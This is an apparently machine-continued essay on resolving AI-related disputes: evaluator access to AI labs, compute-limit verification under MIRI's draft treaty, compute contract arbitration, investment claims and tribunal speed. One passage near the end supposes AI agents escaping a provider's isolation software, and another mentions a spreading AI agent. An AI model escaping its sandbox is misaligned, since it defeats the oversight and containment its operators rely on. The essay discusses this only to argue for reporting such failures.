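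Running the model on the developer's own computers would be enough for most tests, so the expert would not need a copy of its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that a rival could use to run it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remained off limits.

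Secrecy causes more trouble when investigators try to explain their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check them against that evidence. An arbitral tribunal could see the material itself or use a confidentiality adviser, as the PCA's outer-space rules allow. But the losing government might still refuse to accept a finding based on evidence its own experts never saw, especially if everyone who had seen it came from the other side's country.

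If a government refuses to hand over any evidence, the tribunal may have to rely on inference. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ said that a state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when its opponent controls the territory where the evidence lies. But when Britain withheld naval orders in the same case, citing secrecy, the court did not hold the refusal against it. An AI treaty could be stricter and let a tribunal presume that missing logs would have supported the claimant.

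### Experts with ties to the laboratories

A government that loses a case because of an expert's report will check who paid the expert. Few people outside the large AI companies have studied the most capable models closely, and most who have done so needed a company's permission.

METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments and depends on donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. The investigators estimated that this free use was worth roughly $400,000 during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. The investigators said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it.

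The investigators' reliance on OpenAI's goodwill may have mattered more than the money. Reuters reports that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings, and nothing suggests that they hid a major one. Still, a judge would not normally trust a witness who depended on the defendant for future invitations.

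The terms have varied since then. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions. Under the later agreement for METR's six employees, Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks or incidents, though it can require narrow redactions that METR may publicly question. In November OpenAI announced assessments by METR and three other organisations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the teams' members and choose which staff they spoke to. The complaint about the terms is fair, although the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

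A tribunal should not exclude everyone with ties to a laboratory, because that would remove many of the people who can tell a damaged log from a normal one. The Dogger Bank commission included a Russian admiral, whose loyalties were obvious, but its result was credible because admirals from three other countries sat with him and his British colleague. An AI tribunal could likewise let each government in the dispute choose one expert, and appoint others from elsewhere. All the experts should disclose past jobs, shareholdings and research funding, and face cross-examination. Former employees of a rival developer would need checking too, since they might gain from embarrassing the defendant or learning its trade secrets.

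More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation. A tribunal could provide much of this by choosing the experts itself, paying them from a fund that both governments contribute to and deciding what they may publish. Access would be harder to guarantee because a treaty would bind the United States rather than OpenAI. American law would also have to require the company to open its records to the tribunal's experts.

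## Could a tribunal decide whether a compute limit was broken?

A tribunal could probably decide whether a state had hidden a large training run, but it might struggle to decide whether a declared run close to a limit had exceeded it. Draft treaties set limits on the number of arithmetic operations, and data centres have no meter that reliably shows the total. Engineers calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and how heavily they were used, and two honest engineers can reach different totals for the same run.

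### The limits in MIRI's draft

No treaty in force limits the size of a training run. One detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause a catastrophe if developers build it with present methods. MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft as one example of what governments could sign. It contains four limits, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out in full:

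- A state must report any training run above 10²² FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it.
- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which means further training of an existing model.
- States must declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and accept monitoring of it.

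These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft sends disputes to a council of the United States and China, so the tribunal in the examples below is an addition to the draft.

### A dispute over one number

Suppose a state trains a model for 40 days at a site with 1,000 H100s, and another state accuses it of exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula for the total is:

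**chips × peak rate of each chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds**

The peak rate is the fastest a chip could compute if it never had to wait for data. For an H100, it is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Forty days are about 3.5 million seconds, so the site could perform 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the peak rate.

No real site runs at full speed. The total is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ at 40% of the peak, which breaks the limit, and about 8.5 × 10²³ at 25%, which does not. The threshold is near 29%, so the two governments could agree on the chips and the dates and still disagree about whether the limit was broken.

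Industry averages would not settle the dispute. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) found an average efficiency of about 25% across 608 training jobs on H100s, but the average was 35% for jobs on 1,024 chips and 17% for jobs on 768. The accuser would cite the 35% figure, since higher efficiency implies more computation, and the accused would cite the 17%. The accused could also cite the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports 21% on newer Nvidia chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

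Even the developer's own records may be wrong. For one job in the Nvidia study, the training software reported 54% of the peak because it miscounted the work that the model's unusual design required. Counters inside the chips showed 26%, and a corrected calculation gave 18%. At the site in the example, 54% would mean 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 18% would mean 6.3 × 10²³. An honest developer could therefore give the tribunal a log that wrongly showed a breach.

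The accuser may have an easier claim. Even at 25% of peak throughput, the site would pass 10²² FLOP in less than twelve hours, so the state had to report the run and obtain approval. It also had to declare the site, which is far larger than 16 H100s. If it did neither, it broke the treaty regardless of the chips' utilization. The accuser should make this claim first, and argue about the 10²⁴ limit only if it wants a heavier penalty.

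### What counts towards the total

Even if both sides agreed on how hard the chips worked, the tribunal would still have to decide which operations to count. AI chips can save time by using shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. MIRI's draft uses either the number of operations in the original format or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so each 8-bit operation counts in full. If the chips ran at 25% of their peak 8-bit speed, the site would perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations and exceed the limit.

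A run that mixes formats is harder to judge because the draft's wording could support two ways of counting. Suppose a developer performs 3.6 × 10²³ operations in 8-bit format and the same number in 32-bit format, and that an 8-bit operation is worth half a 16-bit operation and a 32-bit operation is worth two. Taking the higher of the raw total and the 16-bit-equivalent total for the whole run gives 9 × 10²³, which is lawful. Taking the higher value for each format separately and adding the results gives 1.08 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit.

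Developers also count repeated calculations differently from the draft, perhaps without knowing it. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. The usual formula leaves out these repeats, counting six operations per active weight in the model for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By this formula, a model with 20 billion active weights and 7.1 trillion tokens would need about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the software repeats the whole first stage of each step, which accounts for two of the six operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁴. The draft refers to "the number of mathematical operations done", which suggests that repeats count. A developer who had relied on the usual formula could reasonably complain.

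Some training also requires a model to produce its own data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did. *Planner-R1* (2025) counts the computing that adjusted its model but leaves out the computing that generated the attempts. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including reinforcement learning. The accuser would say that generating the attempts is part of that process, and the accused would call it ordinary use of a model. The accused would have a better argument if a different model had written the data months earlier for several projects.

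Splitting a run in two would not always help a developer. If it trained a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, paused for a month and then trained it with the same amount again, a tribunal could treat the work as one run of 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the tribunal treated the second half as a separate run, that half would probably count as post-training and exceed the 10²³ limit. A developer might do better by training two models separately and then merging their weights. For such cases, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests tracing the final model back to its random starting point and adding up all the computation that contributed to it. That would require detailed records, partly to avoid counting the same computation twice.

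The model's origin could make the 29% threshold irrelevant. Under the draft, any further training of a model that existed before the treaty is post-training. If the 40-day run started from such a model, the limit would be 10²³ FLOP, and the site would exceed it at only 3% of the peak. An accuser who could prove the model's origin would therefore need little evidence of how heavily the chips were used.

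### What the evidence could prove

Researchers have proposed many ways to check a compute limit, but most cover only part of the calculation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper not yet peer reviewed when released, suggests that states could eventually combine several methods into a reliable system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warned that most methods needed years of research, although inspectors with enough access could sometimes replace the missing technology.

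| Evidence | What it could prove | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and inspections | How many chips the site had | Usable now, if the state admits inspectors |
| Power meters | When the chips were working, and very roughly how much they did | Meters exist, but there is no simple way to convert power into FLOP |
| Network monitors | Whether the chips exchanged data as they would in training | Needs devices and software that both governments trust |
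| Counters inside the chips | The share of the peak achieved | In use at Nvidia, but not secure against a state that wants to falsify them |
| Rerunning part of the work | Whether the declared code and data match the declared model | Needs a secure computing site that both governments trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff knew of a hidden run | Usable now, but depends on staff being willing to talk |

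Power readings don't reliably show how much arithmetic a chip did, because a chip can look busy while it waits for data from memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) therefore considers only jobs in which arithmetic is the bottleneck. A judge could use a power record to confirm that the site operated for 40 days, but not to decide whether its MFU, the share of the chips' peak speed that it used, was 25% or 40%.

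Inspectors could also compare the hours that the chips worked with the hours that the declared run should have taken. The site in the example used 960,000 chip-hours. Inspectors might assume that the developer achieved 40% of the chips' peak performance, since a lower assumption would make it easier to hide a second run. At that rate, a declared run of 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP would take only 600,000 chip-hours. The other 360,000 could have gone to a secret run, or the declared run could have achieved only 25% of peak. Baker and colleagues recognise that honest developers could fail this test, and suggest helping them run their software more efficiently. A tribunal should treat the unexplained hours as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a secret run.

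An expert could try to explain the gap by rerunning a sample of the work on their own chips. If the declared code also achieved 25% there, the developer's account would be much more believable. The expert would still need to compare the result with the original counters, because a cheating developer could submit a deliberately slow version of its code. The treaty should also specify how closely the results must match, since rounding differences can change a model's output even when nobody has cheated.

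Network records would be most useful if the accused claimed that half its chips had been answering customers' questions. With 2025 methods, training required chips to exchange much more data than answering questions did. But reinforcement learning combines both kinds of work, so the records might not clearly show which the chips had been doing.

None of this helps if nobody has found the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The site in the example is about a tenth of that size, so the first sign of it might come from a whistleblower or a spy.

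### Who has to prove the breach

International courts normally require the party that alleges a fact to prove it. In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina argued that Uruguay should have to prove its mill was safe, but the ICJ refused to reverse the burden of proof.

The ICJ was more flexible later in 2010, when Guinea sued the Democratic Republic of the Congo over the arrest and expulsion of a businessman, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo. Guinea could not easily prove that officials had failed to follow the required procedures. The court said that a public authority could usually show what it had done by producing its own documents. The same reasoning would apply to a state that controls a data centre's records.

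MIRI's draft already puts the burden on the operator while the chips are running, since the operator must switch them off if the treaty's technical staff cannot verify what they are doing. After the run, if a state's logs are missing, a tribunal could assume that the chips ran at a set share of their peak, such as 50%. In the example, that would produce a total of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a finding of breach. Developers would need clear instructions beforehand about which logs to keep. Pedersen and colleagues found that only about 20% of the workloads on a group of Nvidia's own clusters had a reported figure for their share of the peak, so a missing figure is not suspicious in itself.

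The tribunal must also decide how certain it needs to be. The ICJ has no single standard, but in 2007 it required "fully conclusive" evidence for Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide. The standard would matter most near the limit. Suppose the chip counters show 30%, which puts the total just above 10²⁴. In controlled tests the counters were accurate to within about two percentage points after corrections, so the true share could be 28%, which would keep the total within the limit. A tribunal might find a breach if it only had to be more likely than not, but would not under a stricter standard. The uncertainty could be larger in practice, because in the 1,024-chip jobs the counters and the developers' own calculations differed by about four points on average.

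The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument over nuclear tests. Their 1974 treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, and MIRI cites it as a precedent for a numerical limit. Each government estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. In the 1980s the United States said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. But the waves weakened less in the rock beneath the main Soviet test site than beneath Nevada, so a formula that worked for American tests overestimated Soviet ones. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

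The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. A compute treaty could include a similar margin for measurement errors. Some developers would plan their runs to use the margin, so negotiators would have to set the official limit below the level they feared.

### Evidence that a government wants to keep secret

A tribunal can easily keep the public out of a hearing. The ICJ must do so if both parties ask, and can do so on its own initiative. A closed hearing would protect a developer's code from competitors, but the opposing government's lawyers would still see it.

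Hiding evidence from the opposing government is much harder. An intelligence service that learned about the site from an employee would worry about exposing that person. The United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case at the ICJ in 1985 partly because, it said, it would not show sensitive intelligence to a court with judges from the Soviet bloc.

British and Canadian courts sometimes use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who can see and challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone who cannot see it. They usually cannot discuss the evidence with that person once they have seen it. In a dispute between the United States and China, the accused government would probably refuse this arrangement, because it would have to trust a lawyer whom its rival had approved and could not tell that lawyer which details were wrong.

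It would be safer to use intelligence only to find evidence that both governments can see. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia let states give prosecutors confidential information to be used only as a lead. In a compute dispute, a tip could prompt an inspection, and the inspectors could count the chips and copy the logs. But if the accused state emptied the building before they arrived, the accuser would have to reveal its source or rely on weaker evidence.

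Judges may also be unconvinced by the evidence a government does reveal. In 2003 the United States told the ICJ that Iran had fired the missile that hit a US-flagged tanker, the *Sea Isle City*, in 1987. Its evidence included images of missile sites and expert testimony about the missile's range, but the court found this insufficient. A satellite photograph of a warehouse with large cooling units would be even weaker evidence of how many operations the chips inside had performed.

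MIRI's draft might discourage intelligence services from sharing information at all. Under Article X, the treaty's technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, without filtering. Read literally, this would require the body to give China an American tip about a secret Chinese site. The same article requires the body to protect confidential information, so Scher and colleagues may not have intended that result. A real treaty would have to let the service that supplied the information decide who could see it.

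### Should technical staff set the limits?

Letting technical staff revise the limits, while a tribunal only interprets the treaty, might seem to solve some of these problems. The best reason for this division is that the limits would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. On that trend, if training a model took 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty took effect, training one of the same ability two years later would take about 1.1 × 10²³. Governments could easily take that long to ratify an amendment, and judges would have no good basis for choosing a new number.

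The draft lets the head of the technical body change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change expires after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has a slower but more established procedure. Its member governments, advised by expert panels, can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds all of them without new ratification.

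The proposed division leaves out disputes of fact, such as the one over the 40-day run. Both governments accept the limit and agree on what it means, but they disagree about the share of the peak. If the technical staff settled that question, the same office would set the limit, measure the run and announce the breach, and the losing government would have good reason to doubt its independence.

Staff could also change the outcome without changing the limit. If they decided to count repeated calculations, a run's total could rise by a third, which has the same effect as lowering the limit by a quarter. If they called this a clarification and applied it to a completed run, the developer would have broken a rule it could not have known about. An emergency cut to the limit could cause a similar problem for a run already under way. At 25% of the peak, the site would have performed 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP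 by day 30, so lowering the limit to 5 × 10²³ FLOP that day would immediately put the run over it. The draft's emergency clause does not address such runs.

A fairer arrangement would let technical staff change the limits and counting rules only for future work, though they could still order a dangerous run to stop. Independent experts would measure a disputed run and state how large their error might be. The tribunal would interpret the rules, decide which government the uncertainty should count against and check that the experts' method was reasonable. In the case over Japanese whaling, the ICJ similarly asked whether the design of Japan's research programme, including the number of whales killed, was reasonable for its stated aims, without judging whether the research was good science.

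The limits could still go out of date if the United States and China disagreed. Under the draft, either country could veto a permanent change, and the tribunal would have to keep applying the old limit even if its experts thought it no longer made sense.

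## Where do companies' disputes over computing power go?

Promises to buy, lease or supply computing power are ordinary contracts, so disputes over them go to the court or arbitral tribunal named in the contract. A company with a complaint against a government may be able to bring it under an investment treaty instead.

### Commitments of 900 billion dollars

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has disclosed some of the largest of these promises. On 10 November 2026, shortly before going public, it filed an amended registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and some payments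 run until 2045.

A confidential prospectus that Reuters saw in September put Anthropic's expected spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade. The first public version of the IPO filing left the total for computing commitments blank, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, and a later version gave $895.4 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The two figures cover different contracts and periods, so the difference of about $380 billion doesn't show that Anthropic bought that much more compute in six weeks.

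In a dispute, the contracts' terms would matter more than their total value. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $111.1 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. It can largely cancel its agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic needed less compute than it expected, Google could claim any unpaid part of its minimum as a debt, while xAI might be paid little beyond the notice period.

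Suppliers can also fail to deliver. Anthropic warned investors that if its partners lost their financing, capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Anthropic's main suppliers are American, so such a dispute might stay in the United States. International arbitration is more useful when the customer and supplier come from different countries and neither trusts the other's courts.

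### A data centre that opens late

Suppose a French developer rents 5,000 AI chips from a Malaysian company at $2.50 per chip per hour, starting on 1 March. The data centre has no grid connection on that date. On 30 April, before the chips have arrived, a new US export control stops their delivery. The service starts 120 days late, and the developer rents the same capacity elsewhere in the meantime for $4 per chip per hour. Its extra cost is $1.50 for each of 14.4 million chip-hours, or $21.6 million.

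Two companies have moved to end data-centre agreements, and neither case is publicly known to have led to arbitration. Microsoft ended an agreement for a data centre that the British company Nscale was building in Essex, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft pulls out of UK data centre deal with Nscale*. Microsoft's reason is not public, but the project had faced repeated delays and grid officials did not expect to supply power until the 2030s. In November 2026, a US trade blacklisting led the data-centre owner DayOne to start ending its contracts with a unit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean compute provider, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*.

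In the example, the contract provides for three arbitrators under the rules of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre. English law governs the contract, and Singapore is the "seat", or legal home, of the arbitration. Singapore's courts therefore supervise the case and can set the award aside on limited grounds, even if the hearing takes place in Paris. The developer and the supplier each nominate an arbitrator, and the centre appoints the third. If the supplier nominates nobody, the centre appoints that arbitrator too.

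The supplier would probably plead force majeure, which excuses a company when an event beyond its control prevents it from performing. English law has no general rule of force majeure, so the arbitrators would ask whether the contract's clause covers power shortages and export controls, whether the supplier could have avoided the problem, and whether it gave notice in time. The supplier could hardly call new chip controls unforeseeable, since the United States has changed them repeatedly since 2022. Turner (2026), in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*, also expects arguments over clauses on who bears the cost of a change in the law.

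The order of events could decide how much the supplier pays. If it applied late for the grid connection, it would owe $10.8 million for the first 60 days. It could argue that the export control excuses the rest, but the developer could reply that the building would still have had no power. In 2019 England's Court of Appeal rejected a similar excuse from a company that blamed a Brazilian dam collapse for missed iron-ore shipments, because the company would not have supplied the ore even if the dam had held. Under a clause with similar wording, the supplier could owe the full $21.6 million, unless the contract capped its liability.

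The arbitrators would order the loser to pay, usually with interest and some of the winner's legal costs. Money is a more practical remedy than delivery here because the supplier could not lawfully hand over chips that the United States had blocked.

The supplier might then try to recover the money from its builder or the grid company. Its contracts with them may name different tribunals, which would not have to accept the first tribunal's view of what caused the delay. Lawyers can avoid this by writing matching clauses that allow joint proceedings, but every company must agree to them.

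### Collecting an award abroad

If the supplier refused to pay, the developer could pursue the supplier's property in any of the more than 170 countries that have joined the 1958 New York Convention, including the United States and China. The convention requires national courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards without retrying the dispute. For example, the developer could ask a Japanese court to enforce the award by seizing money that the supplier held in a Japanese bank.

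A court can refuse to enforce the award only for limited reasons. The supplier might show that it had no proper chance to present its case, that the arbitrators decided something outside the agreement, or that a Singapore court had set the award aside. The court can also refuse if enforcement would violate its own country's public policy. The arbitrators' mistake about how a force majeure clause works would not normally be enough.

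No similar treaty requires national courts to enforce an award that one state wins against another. If a tribunal ordered the United States to compensate Australia for the Medicare break-in, Australia could not take the award to a Japanese court and collect from an American government account. It would have to rely on diplomacy, reputational pressure or lawful retaliation. A French developer with a $21.6 million award could therefore have a better chance of forcing its opponent to pay than a government with a much larger award.

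### Suing a government

Suppose the Malaysian company finishes its data centre and the government then closes it. A foreign shareholder may have no contract with the government, but an investment treaty between that government and the shareholder's home country may let the shareholder start arbitration. The treaty contains the government's offer to arbitrate, which the shareholder accepts by filing a claim.

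Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, expects two main arguments in AI cases. An investor can claim that a new rule breached the treaty's promise of "fair and equitable treatment" by defeating expectations on which the investor had reasonably relied. It can also claim indirect expropriation if a measure destroys most of the investment's value but leaves the investor as its legal owner. A tax rise that only cut profits would be unlikely to qualify. The investor must also show that it has an investment in the country, which is easier with a data centre than with a chatbot that local people use online.

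Many of these cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, which has more than 150 member states. Before registering a claim, ICSID's secretariat checks whether it is clearly outside the centre's jurisdiction. ICSID's *ExxonMobil Petroleum & Chemical BV v. Kingdom of the Netherlands* records that registration took three weeks in that 2024 case. The investor and the state then usually appoint one arbitrator each and try to agree on a president.

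ICSID also keeps a roster, the Panel of Arbitrators. Each member state may name four people, as with the Permanent Court of Arbitration's list, and the World Bank's president may name ten more. The parties can again choose people who are not on the roster. But if they have not formed a tribunal within 90 days of the case's registration, either can ask the World Bank's president to appoint the missing arbitrators, normally from the panel. The roster therefore prevents a deadlock even if the parties choose no one from it themselves.

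ICSID awards have their own enforcement rules. Every member state must treat an award's order to pay money as a final judgment of its own courts, but rules protecting government property from seizure still apply. In 2023 Australia's High Court upheld recognition of an award two investors had won against Spain, without deciding whether they could seize any Spanish property.

Not every investor can use a treaty. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, so a Chinese company that lost money because of American chip controls would need another route, such as investing through a subsidiary in a third country. *AI's industrial revolution*, from the international law firm Freshfields, advises companies to structure data-centre investments with treaty protection in mind. European Union law also restricts claims by investors from one member state against another. The German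 energy company RWE dropped a €1.4 billion case over Dutch coal policy after Germany's highest civil court ruled against arbitration of such claims, according to LexisNexis' *RWE's €1.4bn ICSID ECT claim against the Netherlands discontinued* (2024).

### The claim over Nexperia

Wingtech, a Chinese company, has brought the closest existing case to an investment dispute over AI hardware. It owns Nexperia, a Dutch manufacturer that makes basic chips for cars and electronics, not AI processors. In late September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to limit Wingtech's influence over Nexperia, saying it wanted to stop sensitive technology and production capacity from moving to China. A Dutch court then imposed its own measures, and the Chinese management lost control of Nexperia.

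In May 2026 Wingtech was still preparing its case and put the damage at more than $8 billion, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. Turner reports that by 3 December Wingtech had started arbitration against the Netherlands and was seeking up to $8 billion. No ruling is publicly known.

Two related lawsuits are easy to confuse with this claim. *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang, 2026) describes Wingtech's suit against Nexperia and other defendants for 8 billion yuan, about $1.12 billion. In the Netherlands, Nexperia is suing Wingtech, along with Nexperia's own Chinese unit and former chief executive, for an estimated $2 billion, according to *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (Evertiq, 2026). The arbitrators could award Wingtech compensation from the Dutch state but could not settle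 who owes what inside the company.

Onno Hennis, a lawyer quoted by Techzine, doubts that Wingtech will recover the full amount. He says expropriation is hard to prove and the Netherlands could blame the court's measures for the losses. The minister's suspension of his own order in November 2025 may support that second argument. But a court is part of the state, so the Netherlands would not automatically escape responsibility. Wingtech would probably have to show that the court had treated it very unfairly, which is harder than showing it lost money.

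The Netherlands will also want to rely on national security. Many treaties have an exception for measures that protect a state's essential security, and some let the state judge for itself what is necessary. The wording can change the result. India cancelled the Devas satellite deal partly to keep radio frequencies for its armed forces. In 2016 one tribunal accepted the security defence for the 60% of the frequencies that India had reserved for military use. A second tribunal, applying a different treaty, rejected the defence entirely in 2017.

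Wingtech's claim probably rests on the 2001 investment treaty between China and the Netherlands, which appears to have no security exception. The Netherlands could still argue that it was using a government's normal power to regulate. It could also plead necessity under general international law, but would have to show that it had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

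### Would an AI roster help companies?

A new roster of AI arbitrators for commercial cases would face plenty of competition. The World Intellectual Property Organization keeps a list of well over a thousand arbitrators, mediators and experts, many of whom specialise in technology. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center publishes an annual list of technology specialists. Companies' contracts can also adopt JAMS's AI rules, which provide for experts to inspect an AI system in a secure setting.

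Many compute disputes don't need an AI specialist. Turner expects disputes over construction, power and equipment to raise few new legal questions. Mondaq's *Resolving Data Center Construction Disputes* recommends arbitrators who understand electrical systems and cooling. In the dispute over the late data centre, an engineer who could read the grid company's records would be more useful than someone who had trained a large model.

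AI expertise would matter more if the data centre opened on time but the chips ran slowly. The customer might blame a faulty network, while the supplier blamed the customer's software. The arbitrators would need to understand the software, or appoint an expert who did.

Experts' ties to AI companies would be a problem here too. CNA reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, supply it, buy from it and compete with it. Someone who had worked for one of these companies might have a conflict of interest in a case about another. A new roster of experts whose ties had been checked in advance could help, but an existing institution could instead add a few dozen experts, checked in the same way, to its own list.

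Finance already has a specialist body of this kind. In 2012 a group of experts opened P.R.I.M.E. Finance in The Hague, with a list of specialists for disputes over complex financial products. The Permanent Court of Arbitration now administers its arbitrations. Few cases are publicly known, even though the derivatives industry's main trade body published a model contract clause for sending disputes there.

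Construction companies have a different kind of standing body. Mondaq's *Dispute Resolution In Data Centre Projects* lists the contract forms published by FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, among those commonly used for data centres. FIDIC's 2017 forms provide for a board of one or three people from the start of the project. The board can visit the site, and its decisions bind both companies unless the companies later settle or an arbitral tribunal overturns the decision. For a large data centre, a board that already knows the project may be more useful than a new list of people who could hear disputes.

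### What private arbitration leaves out

Arbitrators in a contract case decide what the companies owe each other, and they consider safety only if the contract or the applicable law makes it relevant. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly. If Anthropic used less computing power as a result, it would still owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments under the terms in its prospectus, and a tribunal enforcing those payments would not consider whether the slowdown had made anyone safer. If a government had ordered the slowdown, Anthropic might be able to rely on a change-in-law clause.

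People outside the contract have little say in these disputes. If a developer and a data-centre owner argued over who should pay for a power failure, nearby residents who also lost electricity could not join the case without both companies' consent. Investment tribunals are somewhat more open, and ICSID's *Decisions on Non-Disputing Party Participation* lists rulings on requests by outsiders to take part. Even when a tribunal agrees, the outsider can usually only make a submission and cannot claim compensation.

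Companies often choose arbitration because it is private, which protects trade secrets but can also hide a recurring danger. If three customers proved in separate arbitrations that the same provider's isolation software had let AI agents escape, regulators and other customers might never find out. A government can require companies to report such failures even if their contracts require confidentiality.

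## Could a ruling come soon enough to matter?

A final ruling would usually come too late to stop a training run or a spreading AI agent, but it could still settle who pays for the damage or what a treaty clause means. Some tribunals can issue an urgent order within weeks, and a few within a day. The fastest tribunals work in fields where the parties consented in advance and somebody is ready to carry out the decision.

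### Three separate waits

A government that brings a case may have to wait for a tribunal to be formed, then for an urgent order that protects its position, and then for the final ruling. A permanent court removes only the first wait. The ICJ is permanent, and its *Pulp Mills* case still took almost four years.

Arbitration can be faster if the treaty sets deadlines. The South China Sea tribunal took about five months to form and gave its final award three and a half years after the Philippines began the case. The EU-UK trade agreement sets much tighter deadlines, and the sandeel tribunal ruled about six months after the European Union requested arbitration.

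A standing court can also issue urgent orders while the parties are still choosing arbitrators. Ukraine requested one in April 2019, after Russia seized three of its naval vessels and their crews. Mondaq's *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea prescribes provisional measures* explains that the arbitral tribunal did not exist yet. The Law of the Sea Convention lets a state go to the permanent tribunal in Hamburg (ITLOS) if the parties cannot agree on another court within two weeks. Thirty-nine days after Ukraine's request, ITLOS ordered Russia to release the ships and sailors. An AI roster could copy this by keeping a few judges on duty for urgent requests.

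In the table, the named cases show how long a procedure actually took. The other entries are deadlines or typical times.

| Procedure | Forming the tribunal | Urgent order | Final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ | Judges already in office | 18 days (Ukraine v. Russia, 2022) to 110 days (Costa Rica v. Nicaragua, 2010–11) | Almost four years (*Pulp Mills*) |
| ITLOS, release of detained ships | Judges already in office | None needed | About a month |
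| Arbitration under the Law of the Sea Convention | Five months (South China Sea) | 39 days, from ITLOS (Ukraine v. Russia, 2019) | Three and a half years (South China Sea) |
| Arbitration under the EU-UK trade agreement | Under a month (sandeel) | None issued | Six months (sandeel) |
| Olympic division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport | Hours | Same day if necessary | 24 hours |
| Fast-track arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce | A few weeks | 15 days, from an emergency arbitrator (2021 rules) | Three or six months from the first conference |
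| Standing board on a construction project | In place from the start | Depends on the contract | 84 days |
| Domain-name panel | Days after the reply | The registrar freezes the name | About two months |

### A ruling within a day

The Court of Arbitration for Sport opens a temporary division at every Olympic Games. Under the rules in the court's *Ad hoc Division*, a panel must decide within 24 hours of receiving an application, unless the division's president extends the deadline. The president chooses the arbitrators from a special list, and everyone on it must be at the Games and available at any time. The parties bring all their evidence and witnesses to a single hearing. In an emergency, the panel can suspend the challenged decision before hearing the other side.

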